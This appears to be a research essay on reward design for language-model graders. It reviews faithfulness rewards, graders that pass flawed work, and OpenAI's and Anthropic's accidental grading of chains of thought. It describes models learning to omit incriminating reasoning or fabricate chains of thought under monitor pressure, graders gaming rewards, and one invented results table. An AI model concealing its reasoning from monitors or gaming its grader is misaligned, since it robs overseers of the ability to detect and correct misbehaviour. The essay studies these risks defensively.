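A reward for faithful reasoning might distract a model from getting the answer right. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, looked for this trade-off in models that answer questions from a set of documents, some of them irrelevant. In the fullest version of their method, CRAFT, the model writes a plan, a list of the documents it will use, its reasoning and an answer. Its reward is the sum of four parts, each worth up to 1:

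- The response has the required format.
- The list of documents matches the correct list, with half credit for a partial match.
- The answer matches the correct one.
- A language-model judge finds that the reasoning follows the plan, cites only listed documents, makes claims those documents support, and leads to the answer. Each of these checks is worth a quarter.

The table shows accuracy followed by the share of responses that the judge found faithful overall, for a model with 7 billion parameters on three question sets.

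| 7B model | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.8% / 58.5% | 56.5% / 83.3% | 57.9% / 76.9% |
| Trained without the judge's reward | 51.5% / 82.0% | 62.5% / 94.8% | 76.5% / 94.7% |
| Trained with the judge's reward | 53.1% / 83.9% | 64.1% / 96.3% | 78.2% / 96.8% |

Rewarding faithfulness didn't reduce this model's accuracy. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with three simpler response formats, and the judge's reward raised both faithfulness and accuracy in all 12 combinations of format and question set, by a little under two points each on average. The 12 results aren't independent, because a single training run for each format covered all three question sets. Most of the improvement in faithfulness came from the other rewards, which suggests that learning to answer correctly from documents improves the reasoning by itself.

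The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, did very differently. When the format included only reasoning and an answer, the judge found 85% to 92% of its responses faithful, but none of its answers was an exact match on any question set. When the format also included a list of documents, 84% to 91% were faithful and again none were correct. When the model wrote only an answer and was rewarded only for correctness and format, it got 24% to 37% right.

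This may be because the rewards are added together. In the format with reasoning and an answer, a faithful response with a wrong answer still earns two of the three points. Before training, the small model answered only 0.4% to 4.9% of questions correctly in this format. At those rates, a group of eight responses would include a correct one for at most 3% of the questions in the hardest set and at most a third of those in the easiest. In all the other groups, rewards could differ only because of format and faithfulness, so the model would have learned little else.

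But the reward may not be the cause, because the model that wrote only answers also had an easier task. Liu and colleagues could have settled this by training the small model on the longer formats without the judge's reward, but they didn't. It is also unclear what the small model's "faithful" responses contained. Two annotators agreed with the judge's separate checks 93% of the time, but they saw only responses from the 7B model.

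A pass-or-fail grader is less likely to fail this way, because even guessing earns the outcome reward about half the time. A grader that has to give a mark out of seven or locate an error could rarely succeed at first, like the small model. A multiplicative penalty would avoid rewarding it for well-supported wrong marks, but would provide no training signal until some marks in a group are right. The developer could also train the grader on correctness alone until it succeeds reasonably often, then add the faithfulness reward.

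### Accepting whatever the work asserts

CRAFT treats a claim as grounded if the cited documents support it, which is reasonable when the documents are the authority. A pupil's page is not an authority, because the grader has to decide whether it is right. If a pupil simplified 36/64 to 3/4 by striking out the sixes, a check that used the page as its source of truth would pass the claim that 36/64 equals 3/4. It would fail the correct claim, that 36/64 equals 9/16, because 9/16 appears nowhere on the page.

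A penalty of this kind favours passing the work. A grader can justify a pass with quotations alone, but to justify a fail it usually has to introduce something the pupil didn't write, such as the correct value or a counterexample. If the grader loses reward for its own reasoning, it loses more by failing the work than by passing it.

Suppose a check flags a share g of the rationales that contain the grader's own calculations, and each flag costs p. A grader believes a script is wrong with probability q. Failing it with an explanation earns q − pg on average, and passing it with a quotation earns 1 − q. Failing is the better choice only when

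q > (1 + pg) / 2.

| Cost of a flag (p) | Share flagged (g) | How sure the grader must be before failing the work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 70% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 90% |

If pg reaches 1, failing the work never earns more than passing it. The outcome reward still discourages a grader from passing obviously wrong answers, because the grader can be nearly certain that they are wrong. The harm is mainly in doubtful cases, such as a right answer that follows from a questionable step, which are the cases where the developer wanted a careful grader.

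This argument rests on reasoning about incentives, since none of the experiments above trained a grader with such a penalty. But even without one, some graders defer to the work they are grading. Park and colleagues' image graders preferred a wrong response even though they could answer the question correctly themselves. Penalising a grader's own reasoning would presumably make this deference worse.

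The best response is to penalise only unsupported claims about what the work contains, and to check the grader's arithmetic with a calculator or an answer key. A developer could test whether a penalty has made a grader too lenient by making one line of a correct solution false, then comparing how often the grader passes the altered version before and after training. Adding such altered solutions to the training data would also discourage the grader from passing flawed work, because it would lose the outcome reward whenever it passed one.

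### Concealing the grader's own solution

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the response that the user sees. A grader's chain of thought may reveal more than its rationale. It might contain "I get 1/4 and so does the pupil, so full marks", while the rationale describes a division that never took place. Developers may therefore be tempted to apply the penalty to the chain of thought as well.

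The grader could avoid such a penalty by reading the working more carefully, or by continuing to compare answers without writing this down. Omitting the comparison is probably easier on a problem as simple as 16/64, because the model can solve it without written steps. On an olympiad problem it may need those steps, so leaving them out would make it less accurate.

OpenAI has a policy against grading chains of thought during training, because a model rewarded for well-behaved reasoning might learn to omit incriminating thoughts while still misbehaving. Ferreira and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and others (2025) in which one language model monitored another's chains of thought, and training the second model against the monitor could lead it to fabricate them.

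In 2026, OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that the company had broken its own policy by mistake. A new automated system had found that graders could see chains of thought in some training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability, its term for how well the chains of thought reveal misbehaviour. But it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it kept its policy.

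Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, saw an early draft of OpenAI's analysis and mostly agreed with it in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The two main lines of evidence are that seeing the chain of thought had no easily measured effect on graders' scores, and that a measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. According to the review, this rules out a large and obvious effect but not smaller ones that could still matter.

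The review's main example concerns GPT-5.4 Thinking, for which the affected grader scored 1.5% of training episodes. Suppose that the model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of those episodes, and that the grader lowered the score only then. The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal but otherwise reason as before, so the monitorability measure wouldn't change. This would involve about 15 in every million training episodes. The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic slip. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they considered the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons.

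The comparison of scores is also too coarse to detect a small effect. Graders that could see the chain of thought agreed with graders that couldn't about as often as two graders that couldn't see it agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly. If a slight change of prompt normally alters 3% of scores, the comparison would miss a 1% effect from the chain of thought. Redwood Research guesses that the training run might have covered ten trillion tokens. If so, a 1% effect on 1.5% of the run would amount to 1.5 billion tokens of training, possibly more than in almost any published experiment on the subject.

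OpenAI partly answers this with experiments that deliberately graded chains of thought. All but one applied this pressure to more samples than were graded for any released model. The grading did not substantially change the properties that OpenAI measured. Redwood Research finds this convincing for those properties, but suggests that rare admissions of bad intentions might respond differently. It judges that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models, and estimates a roughly 3% chance that their training suppressed mentions of misaligned goals or similar warning signs.

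Anthropic has made the same mistake as OpenAI. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function and affected Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

These incidents offer little reassurance about deliberately penalising a grader's reasoning. The companies' mistakes affected a small share of training, and nobody had designed the reward to discourage a particular kind of statement. A faithfulness penalty on the chain of thought would apply to every grading and directly target one kind of statement.

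Concealment should at least be easier to detect in a grader, because graders may commonly rely on their own solutions and a developer can test for this without the chain of thought. Suppose a developer takes 100 sound solutions and replaces the working in each with invalid working that reaches the same answer. The table gives invented results for two graders trained with the penalty.

| | Before training | Grader that learned to read | Grader that learned to conceal |
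|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought mentions comparing answers | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| Invalid working still gets full marks | 40 | 6 | 38 |

A developer who looked only at the chains of thought would think both graders had improved equally. The second row shows that one of them still marks by comparing answers.

It is safer to penalise only the final rationale, base any further penalty on tests like this one, and keep the chain of thought for monitoring. This doesn't remove all the risk. Redwood Research points out that rewards based on a model's outputs can also change its chain of thought, and that a model trained on an earlier model's outputs may inherit that model's tendency to conceal things.
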